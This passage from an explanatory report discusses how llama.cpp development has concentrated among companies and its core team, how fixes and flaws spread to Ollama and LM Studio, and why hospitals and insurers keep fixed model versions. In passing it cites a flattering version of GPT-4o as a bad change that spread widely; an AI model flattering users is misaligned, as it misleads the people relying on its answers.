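Local use spreads computing over many machines, but much of the software comes from the same source. Ollama and LM Studio, another popular program for running models at home, both rely on llama.cpp, an open-source project started in March 2023. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, examined 7,681 changes the project accepted between then and March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months but only about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work.

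The companies that publish open-weight models do little to keep them running on llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each. The models' own developers made only 6.7% of those changes, and at least half of them made none. The llama.cpp core team made 34.4%. In February 2026 its members became employees of Hugging Face, whose site many users also rely on to find and download models.

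Lee and colleagues studied influence over local AI, not security patches, but the concentration they found would also affect repairs. If llama.cpp has a flaw, its maintainers can fix it once, and the fix can pass to Ollama, LM Studio and other programs. A bad change could spread the same way, much as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. Hugging Face could speed up a repair by warning people who download affected files or by making the corrected version the default.

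Neither the maintainers nor Hugging Face can do much about someone who ignores the warning. The project's licence lets anyone copy and modify the code, and an old version keeps working without permission. Programs built on llama.cpp can also lag behind it, so a user who installs every update to one of them may still lack the fix.

### The case for keeping a version

The freedom to refuse an update is also a good reason to run a model locally. A hospital that has tested a model on its own clinical notes knows how that version behaves. If a host replaces that version, the hospital must repeat the tests on the host's timetable. An insurer may need to show, two years after a complaint, how its system sorted a particular letter, which is hard once the model is gone. A local copy would also have kept working through an order like the one in June.

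The insurer can freeze the model's parameters and still update the software around it, including Ollama. An update can slightly change the model's answers, so the insurer should run a short set of tests after each one, but that is much less work than approving a new model. The danger comes from users who freeze the whole system because it works and they are afraid to touch it, and so miss security patches.

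A firm can get much of the same stability without running its own servers. If it uses an open-weight model through a third-party host, that host can patch the software and watch for misuse while the parameters stay the same. If the host drops the version, the firm can move to another host that offers it, or download it. Hosts have little reason to reserve chips for an old version that few customers request, though, so a firm that wants to use one for many years may have to run it itself.
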